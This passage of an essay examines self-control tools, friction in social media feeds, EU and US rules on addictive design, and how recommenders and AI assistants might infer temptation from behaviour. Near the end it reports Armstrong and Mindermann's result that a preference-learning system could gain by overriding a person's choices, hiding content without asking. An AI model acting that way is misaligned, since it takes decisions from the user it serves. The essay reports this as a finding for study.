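The other half of the muscle comparison, that practice strengthens self-control, matters more to anyone who leaves an app unblocked for the exercise. *Does Self-Control Training Improve Self-Control?* (2017), a meta-analysis by Malte Friese and colleagues, covered 33 studies in which people practised overriding their habits, for instance by using their non-dominant hand for everyday tasks. Training improved self-control by 0.30 standard deviations on average, a small to medium effect. After corrections for studies that researchers had probably left unpublished, the estimates fell to between 0.13 and 0.24. The effect was also larger when supporters of the muscle theory were among a study's authors. Friese and colleagues found too little evidence to conclude that overriding habits caused the improvement.

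Enkmann's *Behavior Change Support Systems from a Self-Control Theory Perspective* describes the Chocolate Machine, a device that applied the training argument literally by repeatedly presenting its owner with a chocolate to resist. Owners got better at resisting chocolate and lasted longer on other tasks that took effort. They kept a temptation around in order to resist it, though for training rather than for any satisfaction in the struggle.

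Software has rarely achieved as much. Enkmann reviewed 49 studies of 72 digital tools or combinations of features that people could use to pursue their own goals, and counted a tool as effective if it consistently and significantly changed at least one relevant behaviour.

| What the tool does | Tools tested | Effective | Aimed at digital behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the situation, for instance by blocking or delaying | 24 | 20 | 17 |
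| Changes how the user thinks, for instance by helping her plan | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Trains self-control | 10 | 3 | 0 |

The three successful training tools all targeted particular temptations. In one, people spent four half-hour sessions holding back a response whenever a picture of unhealthy food appeared, and they lost weight. Neither of the two tools meant to train self-control in general worked. In one of them, people's working memory improved after 25 sessions of memory exercises, but they ate as much as before. Even the effects of specific training could fade quickly. In another study, participants lost weight during the training, but the effect was gone a week after the training ended, and a second experiment didn't reproduce it.

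Changing the situation looks much better than training in the table, but most of the situational tools dealt with screens and online shopping, while every training tool dealt with diet or exercise. Body weight changes slowly and depends on many things, whereas a blocker acts directly on the screen time that researchers measure. Enkmann also did not weigh the studies by quality or effect size. None of the studies tested training for phone use, so the figures can't show that it would fail there.

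They do suggest that it would be worth practising on the specific temptation a person wants to resist. If training helps only with that temptation, resisting the video app might make the woman better at resisting that app, but she shouldn't expect it to help her save money or eat less. A parent who leaves a teenager's phone unrestricted to build the teenager's character is counting on the broader effect, for which there is less evidence.

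People may go back to their old behaviour once they stop using situational tools, which is why Enkmann compares these tools to a prosthesis. But a temptation can also weaken without any exercise of willpower, simply because a person gets out of the habit. That may be why the people whom Allcott and colleagues had paid to cut down did not go straight back to their old use. They still had the apps on their phones and had to hold themselves back, so either the resisting or the time away could have weakened the habit. Researchers could test this by paying one group to cut down with the apps available and blocking the apps for another group for the same number of minutes. If practice in resisting matters, the paid group should use the apps less than the blocked group after both the payments and the blocks have ended. If time away is enough, the two groups should use the apps equally, even though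 only the paid group had the strain of resisting.

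## Who sets the friction and who may switch it off

The woman with the video app chose her own thirty-minute limit and any strain it caused her. Companies and lawmakers can also make scrolling harder for millions of people who didn't choose the restraint. How this affects their autonomy depends on whether the restraint is on by default, who can remove it, and how hard it is to do so.

### Four arrangements for one feature

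Infinite scroll loads new posts or clips for as long as the user keeps swiping. An alternative feed might pause after every twenty clips and continue only when she taps a button. She could get the pausing feed in four ways.

| Arrangement | To get the pausing feed | To get the endless feed | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction she installs | Finds a tool and sets it up | Turns her tool off | Endless |
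| A switch in the app's settings | Learns of the switch and finds it | Leaves the switch alone | Endless |
| A default she can remove | Does nothing | Changes the setting | Pausing |
| A rule nobody can lift | Does nothing | Has no way to get it | Pausing |

Friction that a user installs herself has the best claim to respect her autonomy, because it carries out her own decision. But she can install only what third-party developers can build, and they can do little to change how a phone app looks. A switch for friction inside the app therefore gives her an option she might not otherwise have on her phone, and it takes nothing away from people who ignore it.

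A default applies to everyone who never opens the settings. Someone who keeps a feed that pauses by default may prefer it or may not know there is another kind. The same is true of people who keep the endless feed that a company turned on for them. Anyone who objects to friction that nobody asked for should therefore explain why a company's default deserves more respect than a lawmaker's. One answer is that people can leave an app but not a legal system. That is a good objection to a rule that users can't switch off, but a weak one to a default they can change in a few seconds.

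A rule that nobody can lift would restrain the woman much as a hard block does, but she could not call the restraint her own act. Nobody could make an exception for her on Thursday, when her early shift has been cancelled.

The arrangements also differ in how easily she can override them at ten on Tuesday night. If she can bring back the endless feed with one tap, the switch and the default are both as easy to override as the notice she already ignores. If changes to the setting took effect only the next day, as changes to limits did in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, she would still make the decision, but at a calmer moment.

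### Whose job it is to resist

Users still have to find even a good switch and keep it on. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, trace manipulative and addictive design to business models driven by engagement. In their policy brief for the DSA Observatory (2026), they describe the underlying problem as a structural mismatch between providers, who want to extract users' time, attention and money, and users, who have an interest in developing and practising their autonomy. They argue that existing European law addresses improper influence on particular choices but not the conditions that produce it.

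Applied to self-control tools, this critique is that they make the user responsible for resisting a product that other people are paid to make hard to resist. Engineers can test a change to a feed on millions of people, while the woman has to notice that her limit has stopped working, then find and set up a stronger one. If she fails, she will probably blame her own willpower. The Brussels Times opinion article *Europe protects children online. Who protects everyone else?* adds that no user can scrutinise every default setting or resist every nudge. In Heath and Anderson's example, television stations went off the air at midnight, so viewers did not have to set and maintain their own limits.

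The critique explains why it may be unfair to leave everything to the user. A user could still use a blocker tonight while supporting a law that would take years to pass, so the critique does not show that tools are useless. It also covers only part of the problem, since a student can put off an essay by tidying his room, and it leaves open what should replace self-help. The Brussels Times article favours banning autoplay and infinite scroll for everyone, while EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, calls for fairness "by design and by default" in *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (2026).

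### Limits that platforms give their users

A company that earns more when people stay longer has little reason to offer a limit that works. In 2023, TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, who could continue by entering a passcode. Kentucky's attorney general later sued the company, and in October 2024 Kentucky Public Radio published findings from internal documents quoted in the state's complaint. In TikTok's own tests of the limit, teenagers' average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to about 107. The documents also listed improving public trust through media coverage as a measure of the tool's success. TikTok replied that the complaint picked misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context.

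The fall of a minute and a half was about 1.4%, and average use was still 47 minutes above the limit. The limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment cut use by 16%. Those participants had set their own limits, which may have made them more willing to obey them. But they were also adults who had volunteered for a study, and four-fifths of them had to wait for extra time or could not get any that day. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from who set the limit.

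In February 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design breached the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The findings concerned features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission considered TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss and thought its parental controls demanded time and skill from parents. Its suggested changes included disabling infinite scroll over time and adding effective breaks, including at night. TikTok rejected the findings.

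In July, the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about the same four features on Facebook and Instagram, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*. The company can still answer these findings before the Commission decides whether there was a breach.

How easily people can dismiss a tool is an imperfect test of it, since in Meinhardt and colleagues' study an easily dismissed pop-up stopped people sooner than spots over the video did. The minute and a half is better evidence against TikTok's prompt, and regulators could ask every platform for the same figure.

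### An off switch for adults

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would cover most businesses that sell to European consumers. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) summarises the four kinds of feature that adults could switch off under Article 17(1):

- automatic play, or uninterrupted consumption without regular interruption points
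- notifications unconnected to the user's own activity
- rewards for using a service at set times or more often
- features that simulate a personal relationship

Users could disable these features one at a time or all together, according to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026). techUK's *The Digital Fairness Act* says the controls would also have to be clear and easy to use.

Press accounts differ on whether infinite scroll is on the list. TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* includes endless scrolling, while Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026) gives persistent prompts as its example. Infobae's *La Unión Europea propuso que los usuarios puedan apagar el desplazamiento infinito* (2026) mentions infinite scroll in its opening but not in its list of the four features.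 The lawyers' summaries of Article 17 don't mention it either. But an ordinary endless feed seems to fit the description "uninterrupted consumption", and National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* likewise refers to continuous content without pauses. Adults could therefore probably switch off infinite scroll as part of this broader category, even if it isn't listed separately.

The broader wording could matter because, if the right covers only feeds that lack regular interruption points, a platform might show a "take a break" card every so often and argue that users no longer need a switch. The platform would then choose the friction, and it might choose a card that people learn to swipe past. Infobae describes the required pauses as "effective", which suggests a token card would not be enough, but regulators would still have to decide how to measure effectiveness.

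They would also have to decide which services the article covers. It applies to products whose makers intend, or could reasonably foresee, that the design will encourage compulsive or excessive use. The proposal doesn't define "compulsive" or "excessive", but National Law Review suggests that a company's own data may settle whether a product is covered. If engineers tested and refined a feature to increase time spent, the company would have difficulty arguing that it couldn't foresee the effect.

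The same proposal would ban some friction, such as repeatedly asking a customer to reconsider when she tries to cancel a subscription. This is consistent with letting people turn off autoplay, because in both cases the company has, for its own benefit, made stopping take more effort than continuing.

Many critics wanted the features off by default. In the spring, Parmy Olson's column *Hold line on digital fairness* described a draft under which Instagram users who wanted the endless feed would have had to turn it on. The Commission later proposed an "off" switch instead. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, objected that a switch hidden in the settings again made users responsible, although the apps' design undermined their choice. Her Social Democratic group wants companies to activate such features only with the user's explicit consent. Kim van Sparrentak, a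 Dutch Green, called the opt-out a "historic mistake". The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports these objections and a reply from Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, who said that many consumers want the features and that adults should have choice and transparency.

Both sides can claim to support choice, so much depends on how people use it. Most of Allcott and colleagues' participants adopted limits when prompted, but few had sought them out. If people treat an off switch the same way, many who would gladly use it will never find it. A platform could instead ask every user which feed they want, with neither option preselected, and ask again after a few months. This would avoid deciding for people who do nothing, but it would work only if the platform worded the question fairly and didn't ask it in the middle of a clip.

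The proposal now goes to the European Parliament and the member states, which may change it. Infobae cites a forecast that negotiations will take years.

### People who have no trouble stopping

Uniform rules also restrain people who use a feature as they intend to. Broadcasters and publishers made a similar argument to the Commission in April, saying that autoplay, recommender systems and personalised advertising are not inherently harmful, according to News Ghana's *European Media Giants Warn EU Digital Law Must Target Big Tech*. They had an interest in the outcome, since they also called these features vital sources of revenue. But a viewer who wants the next episode to start while she cooks would agree with them about autoplay.

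Invented numbers can show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose 100 adults use a feed, and 30 of them are like the student when the feed's pull is 8. An evening is worth 4 to them with an endless feed and, for simplicity, 10 with a pausing one. The other 70 stop easily and prefer the endless feed, so a pausing one lowers the value of their evening by 2 each. Three of the 30 would install a tool of their own, and six would find a switch that turned pauses on. If the feed paused by default, 15 of the 30 and 60 of the other 70 would restore the endless feed. The remaining ten of the 70 would never get round to it.

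| Arrangement | Troubled users it helps | Untroubled users it costs | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction users install | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| A switch users must find | 6 | 0 | 36 |
| A default users can remove | 15 | 10 | 70 |
| A rule nobody can lift | 30 | 70 | 40 |

The default does best here because most of the people it would harm can turn it off. If the pausing feed harms an untroubled user by only 1, the rule does better, with a gain of 110 against 80 for the default. If it harms her by 3, the rule does more harm than good, and the default still gains 60.

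How much a uniform rule burdens untroubled users depends on what it restricts. If a feed pauses, they only have to tap a button to continue, so the objection to the rule is fairly weak. A daily time limit that nobody could lift would be much worse for them, because it would cut them off even on evenings they were glad to spend on the app.

Some people would reject the totals altogether, because totals offset one person's loss against another's gain. If each adult is entitled to decide about her own evenings, helping 30 people does not justify overriding 70. That principle rules out the fourth arrangement but allows the default, as long as changing it is quick and everyone knows how.

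### Teenagers and their parents

The argument from choice is weaker for children, whose parents already make many decisions for them. Children are also still learning to make plans and keep to them. In October 2023, 42 state attorneys general took legal action against Meta, arguing in part that its features exploited young users' limited ability to regulate themselves, according to a statement by Virginia's attorney general in The Roanoke Star's *Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta* (2023).

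Two American cases reached results in 2026. In one, as Olson notes, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable in March for the addictive design of their platforms. The plaintiff, Kaley, now 20, started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. The jurors found, ten to two, that the companies had been negligent and awarded $6 million in damages, with Meta to pay 70%, according to Dagens PS's *EU vill minska mobilberoendet*. Both companies said they would appeal. The verdict gives companies a financial reason to reconsider how they design products for children, though it does not limit anyone's use.

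The states' case against Meta led to actual limits. *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B to settle social media addiction* (Ashalem de Andres and Alacaci, 2026) reports that Meta, which denied the allegations, settled in August during the second week of a federal trial in Oakland. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) puts the total payment at about $18 billion over ten years, some of it conditional on what TikTok and YouTube do, and reports that the judge approved the agreement by 27 August.

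Under Meta's settlement with the states, users under 18 get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram by default and can't use the main parts of either app between midnight and 6 a.m. They also see a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and again when they reach 60 and 90 minutes in a day. Teenagers can't lift the time limit or the night block themselves; only a parent can (NPR, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026).

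Direct messages are exempt, so the sister's urgent message can get through without anyone having to judge whether it is urgent. Khaleej Times' *Meta to impose 2-hour daily limit, block teen Instagram, Facebook night use* (2026), an AFP report, adds that long-form video doesn't count towards the two hours either.

Two hours is a generous limit. The average for TikTok in that company's documents is 107 minutes a day, and a teenager who spent that long on Meta's apps would never reach the limit. If rival platforms accept equivalent terms, the allowance will drop to an hour per app, with two hours in total across all of them, and the night block will run from ten to seven. Meta argues for involving its rivals because teenagers restricted on one app move to another. The company has a commercial interest in that argument, but Allcott and colleagues' participants did spend some of the time they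 saved on other apps.

A parent who controls the limit is much like the friend who holds a Screen Time passcode, except that the teenager did not ask for her help. Parents will also receive updates when their child tries to change the protective settings. These updates may lead to a useful conversation with a thirteen-year-old, but they may mainly teach a seventeen-year-old to avoid being noticed. A parent who wants her child to learn self-control could loosen the limit in stages and let him set his own for a month, to give him some practice before he turns 18. Bénabou and Tirole's warning about temporary restraints applies most to a parent who leaves all the restrictions in place until then.

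Rules for minors also affect adults, because platforms have to tell the two apart. According to the AFP report, the settlement's targets allow Meta's age checks to mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. If Meta has not verified a new account owner's age within 14 days, it must treat the account as a teenager's, whatever age the owner gave. An adult who would rather not prove her age may therefore face the nighttime limits meant for teenagers.

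The European proposals for minors focus more on features and access. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, would restrict social media for children under 13, require parental accounts from 13 to 15, and add safety by design and age checks for older teenagers. According to Legal 500, the features that adults could switch off under the Digital Fairness Act should not be available to minors. Under the Meta settlement, by contrast, teenagers keep autoplay and the personalised feed unless they or their parents turn them off.

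Removing a feature interferes less with a teenager's choices than capping her time does. Without autoplay or endless scrolling, she can watch for as long as she likes but has to decide to continue, and she gets some practice in stopping. A cap cuts off idle scrolling, but it also cuts off a conversation about homework in the comments. But a teenager with a strong craving may keep tapping "continue" until two in the morning, and a night block would at least get her off those apps.

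Researchers could study how Meta's two-hour limit affects habits by following teenagers who often reach it and seeing what happens when it disappears on their eighteenth birthday. If their use jumps within days, the limit was only restraining them. If their use stays near two hours for months, they have probably formed a habit that no longer depends on the limit.

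## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about temptation

Usage logs could show whether people keep the habit of stopping at two hours once Meta's limit no longer applies. But the logs record only what people do, so they could not show whether an eighteen-year-old who still stops at two hours does so easily or has to resist the temptation to continue.

### Three people who ignore the same video

Suppose Ana, Ben and Clara each have an essay to write, and the same video appears in their feeds. As in the student's case, working has a considered value of 10 for each of them and watching has a considered value of 4. None of them opens the video. Ana feels no pull from it. Ben feels a pull of 3, so resisting it causes him a strain of 3. Clara feels the same pull and strain, but she is glad to have resisted and gains 1.5 for each unit of strain she overcame (k = 1.5).

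The platform's log has the same entry for all three, so a recommender trained on it will treat them all as uninterested, which is true only of Ana. If it then stops showing such videos, Ben gets the relief he wanted, but by accident, and Clara loses something she valued. Ben's relief may not last. If the pull rises to 8 one evening and he watches, the recommender will treat him as interested and show him more.

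Now suppose that on a calm afternoon the platform offers each of them a setting that hides such videos.

| Person | Evening with the video in the feed | Evening with it hidden | What the person would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 10 | Nothing either way |
| Ben | 7 | 10 | Up to 3 to hide it |
| Clara | 11.5 | 10 | Up to 1.5 to keep it |

The offer separates them because they are choosing which options they will have later, not picking one of those options. Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011) make the same point about a dieter in *Temptation*, a survey of economic models of self-control. If he orders high-calorie meals, he seems simply to enjoy them, but if he also avoids places that serve them, he seems to be tempted by them.

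### Keeping an option in case it is needed

Someone who wants to keep the video may simply be unsure what she will want later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people for whom a set of options is always at least as good as any smaller set drawn from it. The economist Sadowski writes Kreps's value of a menu A as

V(A) = Σ μ(s) × max uₛ(x),

where s is a taste the person might turn out to have, μ(s) is how likely she thinks it is, and uₛ(x) is what option x would be worth to her if she had it. For each possible taste she takes the best option in A, then averages over the tastes.

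Suppose Dan feels no pull from the video, but thinks that one evening in ten it will explain something he needs for his essay and be worth 25. With the video in his feed, his evenings are worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 25 = 11.5 on average. So he would give up 1.5 to keep it, as Clara would, and on most evenings his log looks like hers.

The benefit of flexibility can also offset the strain of temptation, so that a person's choices don't reveal it. If Ben needed the video one evening in six, he would get 7 on five evenings and 25 on the sixth, an average of 10. He would then be indifferent to the setting, like Ana, although he still struggled on most evenings.

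To tell Clara from Dan, the platform could ask a question that would also help with Toussaert's participants, which is how much they would value the option if they knew they would never use it. Dan's value should fall to zero, because in Kreps's formula an option that nobody would choose under any taste adds nothing. Clara's should stay at 1.5, unless certainty of success spoils the point of resisting. The platform could avoid this problem by offering to hide the video in the evening and put it in a list that opens the next afternoon. Dan would lose little if he could wait, while Clara would lose the temptation she wanted to resist.

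Clara is a difficult case for the standard theories. The sophistication axiom in Lipman and Pesendorfer's survey holds that adding an option can make a menu better only if the person would choose that option. A researcher who relied on this axiom would conclude that Clara had mispredicted her own behaviour. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2024) allows for another explanation, that people may value the act of willingly giving up one thing for another, apart from the outcome. But someone can enjoy choosing without enjoying resisting temptation. If the platform replaced the tempting video with a dull one that Clara would also ignore, she would still have a choice but no temptation to overcome.

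### Strain or fear of giving in

The amount Ben would give up for the setting is also ambiguous. Suppose Eva has present bias but never feels any strain. On half her evenings she watches the video and ends up with 4 instead of 10, and on the other half it doesn't tempt her. Hiding the video would gain her an average of 3 per evening, so she would give up 3 for the setting, the same as Ben.

Asking Ben and Eva to rank more menus would not help distinguish them. Toussaert cites a proof by Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman that any ranking of menus that fits Gul and Pesendorfer's model also fits a model in which people sometimes give in to temptation but never feel the strain of resisting it. As in Toussaert's experiment, Ben and Eva can be distinguished by what they do, or expect to do, when the video is available. Ben never opens it and doesn't expect to, so present bias can't explain his payment.

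The two kinds of data are therefore more informative together than separately. If someone would give up 3 to hide the video and expects to watch it one evening in ten, lapses account for 0.6 of that amount and strain could account for the other 2.4. The calculation has to use the lapses she expects because the amount she would give up depends on them. If she naively expected none, she would offer too little, and a researcher who subtracted the loss from her actual lapses would underestimate her strain.

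The method can't detect strain in people who always give in. If the pull on Ben were 8 every evening, he would watch every time, feel no strain and give up 6 to hide the video. Someone with severe present bias would do the same. Lipman and Pesendorfer show that as temptation grows relative to considered value, Gul and Pesendorfer's model turns into Strotz's older model of changing preferences. Evidence of strain has to come from people who resist, but an engagement log contains the least information about them.

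Refusing to pay for a commitment is weak evidence that someone has no self-control problem. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe an experiment by Marco Casari in which people chose between $100 and a later payment of $110. Sixty-five percent reversed their choice depending on how far away both payments were. When Casari let these people commit to the later payment, 61.5% did so if it was free, but only 17.9% did if it reduced the payment by $2. Those who declined may not have foreseen their own reversal, or they may have wanted to stay flexible. A platform that charged for a setting to hide tempting content would therefore miss many people who could benefit from it.

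### When longer sessions are worth less

Logs record regretted viewing, unlike strain, but it looks the same as enjoyed viewing. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines what happens when a platform sincerely wants to make people happy but judges their happiness by how long they stay. It compares the platform to a host who refills a bowl of potato chips because the guests keep emptying it.

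In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user watches one clip after another. After each clip, the probability that on reflection she still wants more is q. Once she has had enough, further clips are worth nothing to her. Each clip also has a probability p of hooking her impulsive side (System 1), in which case she watches the next one without deciding to. They call p the content's "moreishness". She can leave only after a clip that doesn't hook her. Before opening the app, she correctly estimates what the whole visit will be worth and stays away if its value is negative.

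Let a be the average value of a clip she wants and W what the same time would be worth elsewhere. A visit has two phases. In the first she wants to be there, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) clips on average and earns her a − W per clip. In the second she has had enough but is still hooked, which lasts for p/(1 − p) clips and loses her W per clip. So, on average,

value of a visit = (a − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

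clips watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

Suppose a is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so she wants five clips. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its clips more tempting and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness p | Clips she watches | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0, because she stays away from a visit worth −9 |

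Sessions get longer with each change down to the fourth row, so each change looks to the platform like an improvement, but then the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, sessions are longest exactly where a visit is worth nothing to the user.

The platform can't avoid this by analysing session length more closely. If p is 0 and a user wants all nine clips, she also watches nine on average, but her visit is worth 18 instead of 6.

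The platform also can't assume that moreish clips are bad. Suppose the clips that hook the user are also better, so that the average value rises steadily from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 1. Session length and value then both rise until p is about 0.55, where a visit is worth about 11.5. Beyond that point, sessions get longer but their value falls, and a platform that kept lengthening them would end up at a p of about 0.94, where a visit is worth nothing.

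Engagement can be a misleading measure of benefit even when nobody is hooked. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that holds people longest differs from the content that serves them best, it is either more moreish or keeps them interested for longer while giving them less per item. A long series of instructional videos does the second when a short one would be enough. If a user's time is worth 1 per clip, ten clips worth 2 each leave her better off by 10, while four clips worth 5 each leave her better off by 16.

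Other data can separate these cases. If a user says she wanted five clips but watched nine, the four extra clips give p/(1 − p) = 4, so p is 0.8. The platform can also insert breaks, which have little effect on someone who still wants to watch but give someone who is merely hooked a chance to leave. A rush of departures after breaks therefore suggests moreish content, as does a rise in the number of people switching on break reminders as the platform optimises for engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against minimising regretted time alone, since it also falls to zero when a user quits the platform altogether.

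Their model leaves out the strain of resisting temptation. In it, a user can leave without effort when a clip doesn't hook her, and she doesn't miss the app when she stays away. The model explains why people watch more than they want, but it doesn't distinguish between Ana, Ben and Clara. A survey about regretted viewing would also miss Ben, because he watched nothing.

### Teaching a feed by refusing

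Ben might ignore tempting videos in the hope of training his feed to stop showing them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, builds on Kleinberg and colleagues' work to ask when this is worthwhile. In Shirali's model, a user decides rationally whether to open an item, but impulse determines how long she stays. Suppose a gossip clip holds her for ten minutes on average and a science clip for four, although she gets more out of the science. If she always opens the science clip, a recommender that maximises minutes will recommend the gossip clip unless she opens it less than 40% of the time, because it would then average fewer than four minutes each time it appears.

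Each time a user refuses gossip, she gives up the small reward it would have brought in return for a better feed later. Shirali finds a critical horizon for each kind of user, which is how far ahead she must look to steer the recommender towards what she values. If she looks less far ahead, she ends up with the feed that serves the recommender's objective. People who really do prefer gossip also affect her feed, because they shape what the recommender shows before it has data on her.

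Shirali also finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click on a button that does nothing else for the user, can shorten the critical horizon considerably. The click lets her show strong disinterest without refusing the item. Friction is usually meant to slow the user down, but here the effort helps her inform the recommender.

The model probably understates the burden on people like Ben. It counts the reward he gives up by refusing, but not the strain, which is greatest for the clips he most needs to refuse. It also assumes he opens a clip only when he has rationally decided to, but someone who taps without thinking can't carry out such a strategy.

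Preferences can also change with the occasion. In one of Shirali's examples, a listener wants calm music while working, but he is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract him. When he is relaxing, he wants to hear the singer. Shirali therefore treats him as a different type of user in each session. If a recommender took his refusal of the singer's songs while working as a lasting dislike, it would serve him badly when he is relaxing.

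*What Makes LLMs Effective Sequential Recommenders?* (2025) takes another approach and trains a language model on how strongly people liked past items and when they chose them. One test checks whether the model avoids items that look like a plausible next choice but that the user later rated poorly, which the paper calls contextual temptations. Such ratings can correct for choices people regret. But people can rate only what they have consumed, so this method also can't learn from a video that Ben struggled to ignore but never watched.

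### Working back from choices to wants

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring what people want from what they do. Researchers usually assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random mistakes, so a daily smoker who wishes he could quit looks like someone who is content to smoke. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) was an early attempt to do better by building present bias and false beliefs into the inference.

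In one study, imaginary people walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. A naive walker takes the shortest road to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. A sophisticated walker with the same tastes takes a longer road that avoids the shop. A computer program calculated how likely each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, present bias and random error was to produce the observed walk, then updated the probability of each combination accordingly.

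In one test, a walker ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by the longer road. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, whereas a model without present bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the detour only as an error. Of 50 people shown the same walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the café. Both figures are close to even odds, and the second is within the margin of error. More usefully, the test shows that a single detour can outweigh two visits to the doughnut shop, because the detour is evidence of the walker choosing which options she would face.

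The detour still has several explanations. When people didn't know what the walker believed, many supposed she had been heading for a noodle shop and found it closed. Evans and colleagues' program allows for that explanation, but not the one that applies to Ben. Their model assumes that resisting takes no effort, so the program attributes a detour to fear of giving in. But a walker might take the same detour to avoid the struggle, even if she would have passed the doughnuts without stopping.

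Adding more biases to the program requires more assumptions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the example of a person deciding whether to buy a gym membership. At the outset, she values buying it and then exercising at 1, going home without buying it at 0, and buying it and then going home at −1. She buys it, but if she gives extra weight to the present, going home may look better once she has to exercise. The paper notes that only exponential discounting, which reduces value by the same proportion for each period of delay, rules out such reversals. For any other kind, researchers have to decide how the person plans around her own future changes of mind, which she could do in more than one way.

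Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour can't settle such questions by itself. They describe a person by a reward, meaning what she wants, and a planner, meaning the mixture of reasoning and bias that turns her wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions. For any reward at all, some planner would produce exactly those actions. Ben's evenings of work, for example, fit all of these accounts:

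| What Ben wants | How he turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
| To finish his essay | Fairly sensibly, with some biases |
| Nothing at all | By a fixed routine that ignores what he wants |
| To do whatever he happens to do at each moment | Perfectly |
| Not to finish his essay | By reliably doing the opposite of what would serve him |

More data wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. They argue that preferring the simplest account wouldn't help either. The second and third accounts need little beyond a description of Ben's behaviour, while the first has to specify each of his biases and its strength. The fourth is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses both the reward and the planner. Part of this argument is informal. Simplicity depends on the language used to describe things, and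 Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is complicated.

The result also applies to the offer to hide videos, because accepting or refusing is itself behaviour. Ben's payment of 3 measures strain only if he chooses his menus more reliably than he chooses from them. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because no observation can establish it. Gul and Pesendorfer make this assumption when they measure welfare by choices made in advance. Sugden rejects it, and more data from Ben's phone would not resolve their disagreement. Some assumptions are still better than others. People often agree about when someone is acting against her own interests, so they must share some of these assumptions, and a system could start from those.

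Even with the right assumptions, a system may not respect autonomy. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that has learned what an imperfectly rational person wants and aims only to get it for her. If it can change her behaviour, it does better by overriding her choices than by leaving them alone. They acknowledge that their mathematics has no term for self-determination. A recommender of this kind that correctly inferred Ben's strain might therefore hide the video without asking him, unless its designers had required it to ask.

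## How a recommender or assistant could decide what to spare its user

Suppose Ben lets an AI assistant manage his feed and notifications from seven until ten, while he writes his essay. At a quarter past eight, a new video is ready for him. As before, working is worth 10 to him, watching is worth 4, and the video has a pull of 3. The assistant has to decide what to do with the video, but it doesn't yet know whether its user is like Ben, who would be glad not to see it, Clara, who values resisting it, or Dan, who may need it for his essay.

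### Four policies for the same video

| Policy | What happens to the video | Who would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | It stays out of the feed until ten | People who would remove temptation in advance |
| Delay | Ben can open it ten minutes after he asks for it | People who would slow a choice but leave it open |
| Show | It appears at once, without comment | People who would let him resist, and people who trust his choice in the moment |
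| Ask | Ben decides whether the assistant should hide it | Depends on when the assistant asks |

Of the two groups who favour showing Ben the video, one hopes he will leave it alone and the other doesn't mind if he watches. People who defend commitment devices support hiding it only if Ben chose that arrangement.

If the assistant asks Ben at a quarter past eight whether he wants to see a new video, it has already tempted him. He can decide more calmly in the afternoon what the assistant will offer him that evening. Someone who trusts the choice made in the moment would accept asking him early as long as he could still change his answer at a quarter past eight.

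Asking users once whether to hide a video can be worth a lot. Suppose seven in ten users are like Ben, who gains 3 each evening the assistant hides it, and three in ten are like Clara, who loses 1.5. Hiding it from everyone gains an average of 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.65 per evening. Asking first and following the answers gains 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, which is 0.45 more. The annoyance of being asked every night could easily cancel that out, but if one answer holds for thirty evenings, a single question is worth 30 × 0.45 = 13.5.

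### What the assistant should add up

A simple objective for the assistant has four terms:

score = considered value − strain + valued resistance − lost options.

Considered value is what the evening is worth on reflection if nothing unexpected comes up. Strain is what Ben suffers while resisting, and valued resistance is any good he gets from having resisted. Lost options are what he misses when he unexpectedly needs something the assistant has hidden.

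The table shows how hiding an item changes the score, with each item considered on a separate evening. In the last column, resisting a temptation is worth 2 to the user, however strong the temptation was.

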